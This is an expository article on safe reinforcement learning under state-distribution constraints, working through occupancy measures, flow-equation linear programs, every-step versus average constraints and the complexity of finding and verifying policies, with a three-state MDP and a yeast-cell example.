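# Safe reinforcement learning under state-distribution constraints: the complexity of finding and verifying policies

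## Markov decision processes and the two kinds of state-distribution constraint

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the actions a controller chooses. Reinforcement learning is a way to find rules for choosing those actions well, often by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the rules must meet. Many of these requirements concern single runs, such as avoiding one state or reaching another with high probability. A state-distribution constraint instead limits the probability of being in each state, or the share of a population there. For example, an operator might require that at most a tenth of a fleet of robots is in the loading bay.

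Such a limit can apply on average over a run or at every time step. Constraints on the average reduce to linear programs, which computers solve routinely. Checking whether a fixed policy meets the limit at every step from a given start is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem, a question about integer sequences that has been open for decades.

### States, policies and the update

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, give an example with three states, A, B and C. In A there are two actions. Action a stays in A, and action b moves to B. B and C have one action each. From B the process moves to C, and from C it moves to A or stays in C with probability 1/2 each.

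A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Papers in verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, use the terms "strategy" or "scheduler". A policy may use the whole history of the run. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so in the example it is defined by one number p, the probability of choosing b in A.

Let μ_t be the state distribution at time t, the row vector of probabilities of being in each state. A stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it, whose transition probabilities form a matrix M_π:

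| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The next distribution is then μ_{t+1} = μ_t M_π. Written out state by state:

- μ_{t+1}(A) = (1 − p) μ_t(A) + ½ μ_t(C)
- μ_{t+1}(B) = p μ_t(A)
- μ_{t+1}(C) = μ_t(B) + ½ μ_t(C)

The last line does not contain p, so the controller's current choice in A cannot affect the share of C until two steps later. The table shows the distributions over (A, B, C) under two stationary policies, starting from the uniform distribution.

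| t | always b (p = 1) | always a (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 1 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/6, 7/12) | (3/4, 0, 1/4) |
| 3 | (7/24, 1/4, 11/24) | (7/8, 0, 1/8) |
| 4 | (11/48, 7/24, 23/48) | (15/16, 0, 1/16) |

Under "always b" the distribution settles towards (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Under "always a" everything ends up in A.

Two other kinds of policy matter for distribution constraints. A distribution-dependent policy depends on μ_t as well as the current state. To hold the share of B at exactly 1/4, for example, the controller can choose b in A with probability 1/(4μ_t(A)), which sends a quarter of the total into B. From the initial distribution (3/4, 1/4, 0), this probability is 1/3 at the first step and 1/2 at the second. The controller needs to observe only the individual system's current state, because it can calculate μ_t in advance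 from the initial distribution and the policy.

A state-blind policy must use the same action probabilities in every state. A probabilistic finite automaton has the same restriction, because each input it reads applies to all its states at once. An ordinary policy can build M_π row by row, taking each row from any action's matrix or a mixture of them, while a state-blind policy can only mix whole matrices.

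### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure ρ records the share of time a run spends in each state-action pair. Its discounted form is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The factor 1 − γ in front makes the entries sum to 1, so ρ is itself a probability distribution. One way to picture it: after each step the run stops with probability 1 − γ, and ρ is the distribution of the state and action at the moment of stopping. Summing over actions gives the occupancy of a state, ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t μ_t(s), a weighted average of the state distributions over time.

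The long-run average version weights all steps equally. It is the limit of (1/T) Σ_{t<T} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) as T → ∞. This limit always exists for a stationary policy on a finite MDP, but if the policy keeps changing over time, the averages can oscillate without converging. A specification must then define which of their limit points count.

The choice of γ can determine whether a policy satisfies a constraint. In the three-state example, when the process starts in state A and follows "always b", the occupancies of A, B and C are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 for γ = 1/2, and about 0.296, 0.267 and 0.437 for γ = 0.9. The long-run averages are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. So a requirement that C have an occupancy of at least 1/4 fails for γ = 1/2 but holds for γ = 0.9 and for the long-run average.

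Occupancy measures are useful because expected costs are linear in them. If c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, the expected discounted total cost is Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) divided by 1 − γ. A budget on that total, the usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning, is therefore a single linear inequality on ρ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a budget of 2 becomes Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ 0.2.

### The safe set

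The safe set H contains the allowed distributions. Here it is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, including its boundary. One standard way to describe H is by a list of linear inequalities, together with the conditions that each distribution's entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The other is by a list of corner points, in which case H is the set of all their weighted averages.

In the three-state example, the requirement μ(C) ≥ 1/4 is one inequality. The same set is a triangle with corners (0, 0, 1), (3/4, 0, 1/4) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). These two descriptions are about equally short, but with more states the list of corners can become much longer. Capping each of 20 states at 0.1 takes 20 inequalities, while the resulting set has 184,756 corners, each of which puts exactly 0.1 on ten states and nothing on the others. Somebody writing a specification will nearly always have inequalities,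 and converting them to corners may not be practical. The choice of description also affects complexity results, which measure running time against the length of the input. *Distribution-based objectives for Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Genest and Vyas, 2018) gives different complexity results for one of its problems depending on which description the algorithm receives.

An occupancy constraint requires ρ to lie in H. If H concerns only states, the constraint applies to the sums ρ(s), but an occupancy constraint can also involve actions, for example to limit how often the controller uses a resource-intensive action. An every-step constraint requires μ_t to lie in H for every t.

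### Why the average can hide a violation

Suppose an MDP has two states, 1 and 2, and one action that always moves the system to the other state. If the system starts in state 1, the distributions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on, and the long-run average occupancy is (1/2, 1/2). A cap of 0.6 on state 1 then holds on average but fails at every other step, when state 1 has probability 1.

The problem remains under discounting. The discounted occupancy of state 1 is 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.53 for γ = 0.9 and 0.67 for γ = 1/2, so the cap holds exactly when γ is at least 2/3. Whether the every-step version holds depends only on the starting distribution. If the share of state 1 begins at x, it alternates between x and 1 − x, so the cap holds at every step exactly when x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

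The every-step constraint implies the occupancy constraint. If μ_t lies in H at every step, the occupancy of states does too, because it is a weighted average of the μ_t (or a limit of such averages) and H contains all averages of its points. The converse is false, especially under the long-run average, where any finite stretch of the run has no weight in the limit and the occupancy constraint therefore does not restrict the first million steps at all.

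Which version to use depends on what the limit is for. Energy use, wear and money add up over time, so it is reasonable to limit their average. The every-step version is right for capacities, concentrations and anything else that does damage as soon as it exceeds the limit. For example, if a room holds only sixty of a hundred robots, leaving it empty in the morning does not make it safe to exceed sixty at noon. The every-step version is harder to compute with because it requires infinitely many vectors to lie in H, while an occupancy constraint requires only one.

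### What a distribution constraint guarantees

The equation μ_t(s) = 0.1 can mean either that a single system has a 10% chance of being in state s at time t, or that a tenth of a population is in s at that time. Populations in the literature include robot swarms, cells and biochemical reagents. The same mathematics also fits drug molecules spreading between the organs of a body. Akshay and colleagues give the example of a chemical reaction network in which the concentration of a particular complex must never exceed 10%.

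The 2018 paper by Akshay and colleagues works with a simplified population of yeast cells under stress. Each cell has a high, medium or low concentration of a certain protein, and one time step might be 15 seconds. Two actions are available, a saline or a sorbitol substrate, and each has its own transition matrix:

| Concentration now | Next, on saline (high, medium, low) | Next, on sorbitol (high, medium, low) |
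|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Low | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

The safe set H contains the distributions in which the share of high-concentration cells is between 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose the population starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), on the edge of that range. After one step on saline, the high share is 0.475. After one step on sorbitol, it is 0.25, which is still allowed, but a second step on sorbitol takes it to 0.22, outside H. Switching to saline for the second step gives 0.315 instead.

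If the experimenter has to put all the cells on the same substrate, the policy is state-blind, and one step from this start can bring the high share to anywhere from 0.25 to 0.475. If each cell can get a substrate suited to its own state, the range widens to 0.2 to 0.525. The extra control adds ways to leave H as well as ways to stay in it, but the experimenter can avoid the ones that leave.

A distribution constraint can hold at every step even when a single system is certain to enter the state it limits. If a fair coin decides the starting state in the earlier two-state cycle, then μ_t = (1/2, 1/2) at every step, and the cap of 0.6 on state 1 always holds. Yet every run enters state 1 within its first two steps and returns every other step, so the constraint doesn't help if state 1 is a collision. A tighter cap doesn't fix this. A system that is in a bad state with probability 0.1 at each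 step, independently of the other steps, has a 99.5% chance of being there at least once in 50 steps.

A designer who wants to limit the chance of *ever* entering a bad state can change the model so that the system never leaves that state after entering it. Then μ_t(bad) is the probability of having entered by time t, and capping it at every step also caps the probability of ever entering. In this special case, the every-step constraint becomes an ordinary reachability question about runs, which standard methods answer in polynomial time.

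Large populations get a stronger guarantee. If each of 100 robots is independently in a given room with probability 1/2, the number in the room has a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds 60 about 2% of the time. With 10,000 robots, the share in the room has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and practically never exceeds 60%. The models treat the population as a fluid and ignore this sampling noise, so a small swarm needs some margin in H.

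### Four readings of the same probabilities

An MDP has two sources of probability: the policy's random choice of action and the random transition that follows. Each can be read as chance or as mass. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Tsai, Phalakarn et al., 2025) works out all four combinations. In its example, the whole mass starts in state q0, where the policy chooses action a with probability 0.4 and action b with probability 0.6. Action a leads to q1 or q2 with probability 0.5 each, and action b leads to q1 with probability 0.1 and to q2 with probability 0.9.

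| Choice of action | Transition | Shares of (q1, q2) after one step | Reaching a target set with at least a given probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance | chance | (1, 0) with probability 0.26; (0, 1) with 0.74 | polynomial time from a single starting state |
| chance | mass | (0.5, 0.5) with 0.4; (0.1, 0.9) with 0.6 | undecidable for state-blind policies |
| mass | chance | (1, 0) with 0.05; (0.6, 0.4) with 0.05; (0.4, 0.6) with 0.45; (0, 1) with 0.45 | #P-hard |
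| mass | mass | (0.26, 0.74) for certain | Positivity-hard |

(The 0.26 in the first row is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1. The paper's text has 0.27 there, apparently a slip. "#P-hard" means at least as hard as counting the solutions of problems such as subset sum, where the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target.)

The first row is the standard MDP, a single system in which both actions and outcomes are random. The last row is the population model, in which nothing is random. Tsai and colleagues illustrate the mixed cases with a casino and an exam. A gambler can split a fund between several games, so the choice of action divides a mass, but each game has a single random outcome. An examiner picks one problem set at random and gives it to everybody, and known fractions of the candidates then get each grade.

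In all four rows the average share of q1 is 0.26, so a cap of 0.3 on q1, applied to μ_1, holds in every row. But the cap does not guarantee the same thing in each. In the last row at most 30% of the population is ever in q1 at that step, while in the exam-like row there is a 40% chance that half the population is. Before relying on a distribution constraint, it is therefore worth checking whether the random outcomes of different members of the population are independent. A common shock, such as one weather system over a whole fleet of drones, affects all members together, and a constraint on μ_t only limits the average over the shock's possible outcomes.

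PCTL*, a standard logic for specifying the behaviour of probabilistic systems, cannot express properties of μ_t. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic that can, but no algorithm can check all of its formulas, even on Markov chains. They identify two fragments for which algorithms exist. One allows only comparisons of a probability with 0 or 1, and the other allows only comparisons with 1 and tests of equality between probabilities, so neither fragment as it stands allows a numerical cap of 0.6.

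### The decision problems

Complexity theory studies yes-or-no questions. Four such questions cover most of what a designer needs to know, and the three-state example, with H = {μ(C) ≥ 1/4} required at every step, illustrates each one.

- Policy verification: given a policy and a starting distribution, does the policy meet the constraint? From the uniform start, "always a" gives C the shares 1/3, 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8, so it fails at t = 3. "Always b" meets the constraint forever, as Akshay and colleagues prove.
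- Policy existence from a given start: does any policy meet the constraint from this distribution? From the uniform start the answer is yes, since "always b" does.
- Policy existence from some start: is there at least one distribution in H from which some policy works? Yes again. Under "always b" the distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) never changes, and it lies in H.
- Policy existence from every start in H: does each distribution in H have a policy that works from it? Here the answer is no. The corner (3/4, 0, 1/4) lies in H, but one step later the share of C is 1/8 whatever the controller does.

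The literature calls the three existence problems initialized, existential and universal safety. Answers to the last two can settle the first. If no start works, the given one does not either, and if every start in H works, so does the given one, as long as it lies in H. The 2018 paper by Akshay and colleagues points this out. This is useful because existential and universal safety have algorithms, whereas initialized safety already contains the Positivity-hard problem for Markov chains. The cases left unsettled are those where some starts in H work and others do not, as in the example above.

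If a policy violates a constraint that must hold at every step, computing μ_1, μ_2, μ_3 and so on will eventually produce a distribution outside H. This procedure never ends when the policy is safe, and checking finitely many steps does not by itself prove safety. A verification algorithm would also need a criterion for when it can stop checking.

### The complexity classes

The answers to these problems come in a handful of standard grades:

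- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input; linear programming is one.
- NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP is the same with no answers: a short certificate shows that the answer is no, such as a starting distribution from which every policy fails.
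- PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. It includes all of P, NP and coNP.
- The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is at least as hard as everything in NP, and it lies in PSPACE.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it may run.

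A problem is hard for a class if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

Two results from October 2026 affect how to read these labels. First, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis says that deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. "NP-hard" therefore no longer supports the once-common reading that the worst cases need exponential time, although the result does not by itself put NP-hard problems in P. Second, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that deciding sentences of the form "there exist real numbers such that for all real numbers..." is in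 the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE. Purely existential sentences are a special case, so PSPACE now overstates how hard they are. Neither result gives a designer a faster solver for a particular MDP.

"Positivity-hard" is a different kind of label from these. An algorithm for a Positivity-hard problem would also decide whether every term of an integer linear recurrence sequence is non-negative, and nobody knows whether an algorithm for that question exists. *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still open in July 2026, along with the Skolem Problem, which asks whether such a sequence has a zero term. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still listed the Skolem Problem as open in November. A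 Positivity-hard problem may therefore turn out to be decidable.

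## Finding and checking a policy under occupancy constraints

Finding a safe policy for an MDP reduces to finding an occupancy measure that some policy can produce and that lies in the safe set H. In the discounted case, a short list of linear equations exactly describes the occupancy measures that policies can produce.

### The flow equations

Take any policy, even one that uses the whole history of the run. Write P(s'|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The system is in s' at time t+1 only if some action took it there from wherever it was at time t, so

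Pr(s_{t+1} = s') = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Now multiply both sides by (1 − γ)γ^{t+1} and add them up over all t ≥ 0. The right side becomes γ Σ P(s'|s,a) ρ(s,a). The left side becomes the occupancy of s' without its t = 0 term, which is (1 − γ)μ_0(s'). Putting that term back gives one equation for each state s':

Σ_a ρ(s',a) = (1 − γ) μ_0(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) ρ(s,a).

These are the flow equations. They can be read as describing a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step and then restarts from μ_0. The left side is how often the process is in s', and the right side is how often it arrives there, by a restart or an ordinary transition. Summing the equations over all states shows that the entries of ρ add up to 1, so no separate equation is needed for this.

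The three-state example has four unknowns: ρ(A,a), ρ(A,b), ρ(B) and ρ(C). With a start in A and γ = 0.9, the equations are:

- A: ρ(A,a) + ρ(A,b) = 0.1 + 0.9 ρ(A,a) + 0.45 ρ(C)
- B: ρ(B) = 0.9 ρ(A,b)
- C: ρ(C) = 0.9 ρ(B) + 0.45 ρ(C)

The last one simplifies to ρ(C) = (18/11) ρ(B), or about 1.64 ρ(B), for every policy. Any policy that spends time in C must therefore also spend time in B, in that fixed ratio.

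### From a solution back to a policy

Every policy satisfies the flow equations. The converse is more useful: every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy, and a simple division recovers that policy. Let ρ(s) = Σ_a ρ(s,a) and set

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / ρ(s),

with any action probabilities at all in states where ρ(s) = 0. Then ρ(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s) everywhere, and the flow equations turn into

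ρ(s') = (1 − γ) μ_0(s') + γ Σ_s ρ(s) M_π(s,s'),

where M_π is the transition matrix under π. The true state occupancy of π satisfies this system too, so it remains to show that the system has only one solution. If two solutions differ by a vector d, then d = γ d M_π. Multiplying by a transition matrix cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of d's entries, so that sum is at most γ times itself, and since γ < 1 it must be zero.

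The argument also shows that policies with memory can do no better than stationary ones. The ρ of a policy that uses the whole history solves the flow equations, so the division gives a stationary policy with the same ρ. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) state that a stationary random policy is always enough to be optimal under a constraint, while a stationary deterministic policy is enough when there is no constraint.

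Since the flow equations are linear and ρ is non-negative, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies. In the example, the polytope is a line segment whose endpoints come from "always a" and "always b".

Any action will do in states with ρ(s) = 0, because the choice does not change the occupancy measure. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) makes the same point for runs of fixed length. This is true for the start used in the calculation, but if somebody later runs the policy from a different start, the system may reach those states, and then the arbitrary choice matters.

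*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that no linear program is known with the policy itself as the unknown, although optimising over the action probabilities directly would be more natural. The obstacle in the example is that the limit on ρ(B) is linear in ρ but not in the action probabilities. If p is the probability of b in A, then ρ(B) = 0.9p / (1 + 2.373p), which is nonlinear in p.

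### Existence as a linear program

Policy existence now reduces to finding a ρ ≥ 0 that satisfies the flow equations and lies in H. If H is given as a list of inequalities, we add them to the flow equations. If it is given as a list of corners, we add a non-negative unknown weight for each corner and require that the weights sum to 1 and that the weighted average of the corners equals ρ. Both descriptions give a linear program of polynomial size, so the problem is in P. An MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions per state has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 flow equations, which is an ordinary size for a solver. The designer can also add any linear objective, such as expected reward, with almost no extra computation.

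The method is much older than safe reinforcement learning. Cyrus Derman's *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* (1970) covers limits on how often a process uses each state and action. Lodewijk Kallenberg worked out the linear programs for the discounted and average cases in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983), and Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) still cites Altman for the basic model.

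When no policy meets the constraints, linear programming also supplies a proof. Suppose the designer wants ρ(B) ≤ 0.15 and ρ(C) ≥ 0.3 in the example. The first limit and the flow equation for C imply ρ(C) ≤ 0.245, which contradicts the second limit. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every infeasible linear program has a weighted sum of rows that cannot hold. The rows with non-zero weight show which requirements conflict, which is often what the designer needs to know.

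The starting distribution μ_0 can also be a variable, because it enters the flow equations linearly. Deciding whether some start allows a policy that meets the constraints is therefore another linear program. With ρ(B) capped at 0.15, letting the designer choose the start raises the largest possible ρ(C) from 0.245 to 0.427, and the best start is C.

To check whether an acceptable policy exists for every start in a polytope, it is enough to test the polytope's corners. If each corner has an acceptable ρ, then a start that mixes the corners has the same mixture of those ρ's, which also lies in H. The policy may differ from start to start. The test is fast when the polytope is given as a list of corners, but may be slow when it is given as inequalities.

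Solutions of these programs need little randomness. With n states and m limits, each a single inequality, a corner of the feasible region has at most n + m positive entries, because each needs its own constraint. Every state the policy visits has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most m for additional actions. With a single limit, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

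### The example with a cap of 0.15

Let the objective be to maximise ρ(C) from a start in A, with γ = 0.9 and the limit ρ(B) ≤ 0.15. Because ρ(C) is always 18/11 of ρ(B), the optimum uses the entire allowance:

- ρ(B) = 0.15, so ρ(C) = 18/11 × 0.15 ≈ 0.245.
- The equation for B gives ρ(A,b) = 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.167.
- A has the remaining occupancy, ρ(A) = 1 − 0.15 − 0.245 ≈ 0.605.
- The policy therefore plays b in A with probability 0.167/0.605 ≈ 0.276.

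| Policy | p | ρ(A) | ρ(B) | ρ(C) | ρ(B) ≤ 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| optimum | 0.276 | 0.605 | 0.150 | 0.245 | yes |
| always b | 1 | 0.296 | 0.267 | 0.437 | no |

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every unconstrained optimum exceeds a budget, every constrained optimum uses all of it. This is why the optimum sits exactly at the cap. Suppose a constrained optimum had some budget left. Because the polytope is convex, mixing its occupancy measure with a small share of an unconstrained optimum's gives another achievable occupancy measure. This mixture has a higher reward and, if the share is small enough, stays within the budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

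A deterministic policy is limited to the first or last row of the table, so the best it can do within the cap is ρ(C) = 0. Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the general problem harder, for reasons given in the next section.

The ratio 18/11 is also the rate at which the best ρ(C) rises as the cap is loosened, so moving the cap from 0.15 to 0.16 raises the best ρ(C) from 0.245 to 0.262. Linear-programming solvers report these rates, called dual values, along with the solution. A designer can use them to see which limits would improve the result most if loosened.

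Many algorithms for constrained MDPs put a penalty in the reward instead of writing down the linear program. Vaswani and colleagues analyse one that solves an ordinary MDP with this penalty, adjusts the penalty according to how far the resulting policy is from the limit, and repeats. In the example, "always b" is optimal when the penalty on B is below 18/11, "always a" is optimal when it is above 18/11, and every policy ties at exactly 18/11. A solver that returns only deterministic policies will never return the 0.276 policy. The algorithm therefore outputs a mixture of all the policies it found, from which one is chosen at random at the start of the run and followed throughout. Here the right mixture chooses "always b" with probability 0.562, because 0.562 × 0.267 = 0.15.

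To convert such a mixture into one stationary policy, one averages the occupancy measures and then divides by each state's total occupancy, which gives p = 0.276 again. Li and colleagues build the policy their algorithm returns in this way. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives p = 0.562, and that policy has ρ(B) ≈ 0.217, well over the cap.

### Checking a fixed policy

For a given stationary policy there is nothing left to optimise. The row vector of state occupancies solves

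ρ (I − γM_π) = (1 − γ) μ_0,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of n equations in n unknowns with exactly one solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in a polynomial number of operations. Multiplying by π(a|s) gives the occupancies of state-action pairs if the constraint involves actions. The last step is to test whether the result lies in H: substitute it into the inequalities, or, if H comes as a list of corners, solve a small linear program for the weights.

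The same check can also be done backwards, by computing a value for each start state. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) evaluates fixed policies by solving (I − γM_π) w = c, where c(s) is the expected cost of one step in s and w(s) is the expected discounted total cost from a start in s. Setting c to 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, then multiplying w by 1 − γ, gives the occupancy of B from each start state. Under the 0.276 policy, this occupancy is 0.150 from A, 0.210 from B and 0.123 from C.

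So the policy that is optimal from A breaks the cap if the system starts in B. For a random start μ, the occupancy of B is the weighted average of the three numbers, and the policy meets the cap exactly when

0.150 μ(A) + 0.210 μ(B) + 0.123 μ(C) ≤ 0.15.

The forward system is better for testing one start against many limits, and the backward system for testing one limit against many starts.

A distribution-dependent policy changes its transition matrix over time, so no single system of this kind describes it. Discounting still makes an approximate check easy, because steps from time T onwards have total weight γ^T. With γ = 0.9, the first 100 steps determine every occupancy to within 0.00003. This is enough to tell whether the policy meets the constraints unless its occupancy is extremely close to the edge of H.

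### The same policy at every step

Now suppose the cap of 0.15 on B has to hold at each step. The policy that was optimal under the occupancy constraint fails at once, because it sends 0.276 of the total from A to B in the first step:

| t | μ_t(A) | μ_t(B) | μ_t(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.145 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.544 | 0.143 | 0.313 |
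| 5 | 0.551 | 0.1499 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 0.549 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
| limit | 0.547 | 0.151 | 0.302 |

The cap holds at steps 3, 4 and 5, then fails by a small margin at every step from 6 onwards. The discounted average is still 0.15 because B has zero occupancy at step 0, which carries a tenth of the total weight.

Tightening the limits on ρ does not solve the problem in general, because ρ does not determine the state distribution at each step. The mixture that picks "always b" with probability 0.562 at the start has the same occupancy measure as the stationary 0.276 policy, but it puts probability 0.562 on B at step 1. A cap of 0.3 on B at every step would allow the stationary policy and rule out the mixture, whereas any condition on ρ, linear or not, must allow both or rule out both.

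In this example, no policy that starts from A and satisfies the every-step cap can have ρ(B) above 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, because B is empty at step 0 and holds at most 0.15 afterwards. The highest possible ρ(C) is therefore 18/11 × 0.135 ≈ 0.221. A distribution-dependent policy attains this by holding B at exactly 0.15 from step 1 on, whereas a stationary policy needs p ≤ 0.15 to satisfy the cap at step 1, which limits its ρ(C) to 0.163.

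Enforcing the cap at every step lowers the objective by about a tenth if the policy can adapt to the state distribution as it changes, and by about a third if the policy must be stationary. Under the occupancy constraint, requiring a stationary policy did not lower the objective.

If the requirement ends at a final step T, linear programming can still handle it. The program has a separate vector of unknowns for each time step, d_t(s,a) = Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), and flow equations link each step to the next. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* uses this form. Li and colleagues use a similar one for cumulative limits, which cover a whole run, and stepwise limits, which cover a single step. Requiring every d_t up to step T to respect H adds only linear inequalities. The three-state example has 404 unknowns up to step 100. The resulting policy is π_t(a|s)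 = d_t(s,a)/Σ_a d_t(s,a), which may vary with time. The method does not work for a system that has to run indefinitely, because the program would be infinite.

### Long-run averages and steady-state control

The long-run average version drops the starting term from the flow equations and adds the total back in:

Σ_a ρ(s',a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) ρ(s,a), and Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) = 1.

This is because, over any run, the number of times the process enters a state and the number of times it leaves differ by at most one, so over T steps the two frequencies differ by at most 1/T. These equations exactly describe the achievable averages if, under each stationary policy, the process has only one recurrent class, meaning a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. If there are several, the averages depend on which one the process enters, and the equations need additions described in the next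 section.

In the example, the equations give ρ(C) = 2ρ(B) and ρ(A) = 1 − 3ρ(B). With ρ(B) capped at 0.15, the best averages over (A, B, C) are (0.55, 0.15, 0.30), and the policy plays b with probability 0.15/0.55 = 3/11, or about 0.273. When started from A, this policy also breaks the every-step cap at step 1. But if the starting distribution is (0.55, 0.15, 0.30), it never changes and the cap holds at every step.

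S. Akshay, Nathalie Bertrand, Serge Haddad and Loïc Hélouët studied the case where H is a single point in *The Steady-State Control Problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2013). They asked whether some policy makes the state distribution converge to a given target. They considered ergodic MDPs, in which, under any given stationary policy, the process keeps returning to every state and the distribution converges to the same limit from any start. They proved that stationary policies suffice, even though the question allows randomized policies with full memory, and that a linear program answers the question in polynomial time.

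The three-state MDP is not quite ergodic, because "always a" never leaves A, but it has a single recurrent class under each stationary policy, so the same equations apply. Their solutions are the distributions (1 − 3y, y, 2y) with y between 0 and 1/4. The target (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) is one of these, and p = 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 achieves it. The uniform distribution is not, so no policy can hold the system there, although the system can start there.

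Solving the equations for long-run averages does not guarantee that the state distribution converges, so convergence is an extra condition. The two-state cycle has long-run averages, but its distribution never settles when it starts from state 1. A designer who solves the average equations for an MDP with cycles like this gets the right averages, but the distribution does not reach a steady state.

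Checking a fixed stationary policy is again a matter of linear algebra, whatever the number of recurrent classes. Lu and colleagues use the system

(I − M_π) g = 0, g + (I − M_π) h = c,

where g(s) is the long-run average cost from a start in s, and h is an auxiliary vector. There are 2n unknowns. The vector h may have many solutions, but g has exactly one. For a cap on a state, c is once more 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

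### What strongly polynomial linear programming changes

Linear programming has been known to be in P since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this result is only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of bits in the data. For an MDP, those bits are in the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the limits. Replacing 0.33 with 0.3333333333 in a transition matrix leaves the states and actions unchanged but weakens the guarantee on the number of operations.

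A strongly polynomial algorithm removes this dependence. Its operation count depends only on the number of unknowns and rows, and for rational data the intermediate numbers stay of polynomial length. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century. OpenAI published one on 24 November 2026, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, counts it among the big recent advances in the subject.

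Lu and colleagues review earlier partial results of this type for MDPs. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick gave a strongly polynomial method for a fixed discount factor, but its bound depends on 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and a million for γ = 0.999999. Post and Ye gave one that works for any discount factor if the transitions are deterministic. Neither result covers MDPs with extra limits on ρ.

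Finding a policy under occupancy constraints is as general as linear programming over bounded regions. In an MDP with a single state and many actions, the flow equations require only that the action frequencies sum to 1, so H alone determines the shape of the feasible region. After rescaling, that shape can be any polytope. Results that exploit the special structure of MDPs therefore cannot cover this problem, but the new algorithm covers it for both discounted and long-run average constraints and for any γ.

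The gain is clearest when γ is extremely close to 1, because a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ) becomes useless while the new bound doesn't change. People sometimes use such a γ as a substitute for the long-run average. Lu and colleagues cite a result of Boros and others that the γ needed for this may be exponentially close to 1, even with one controller and one random position.

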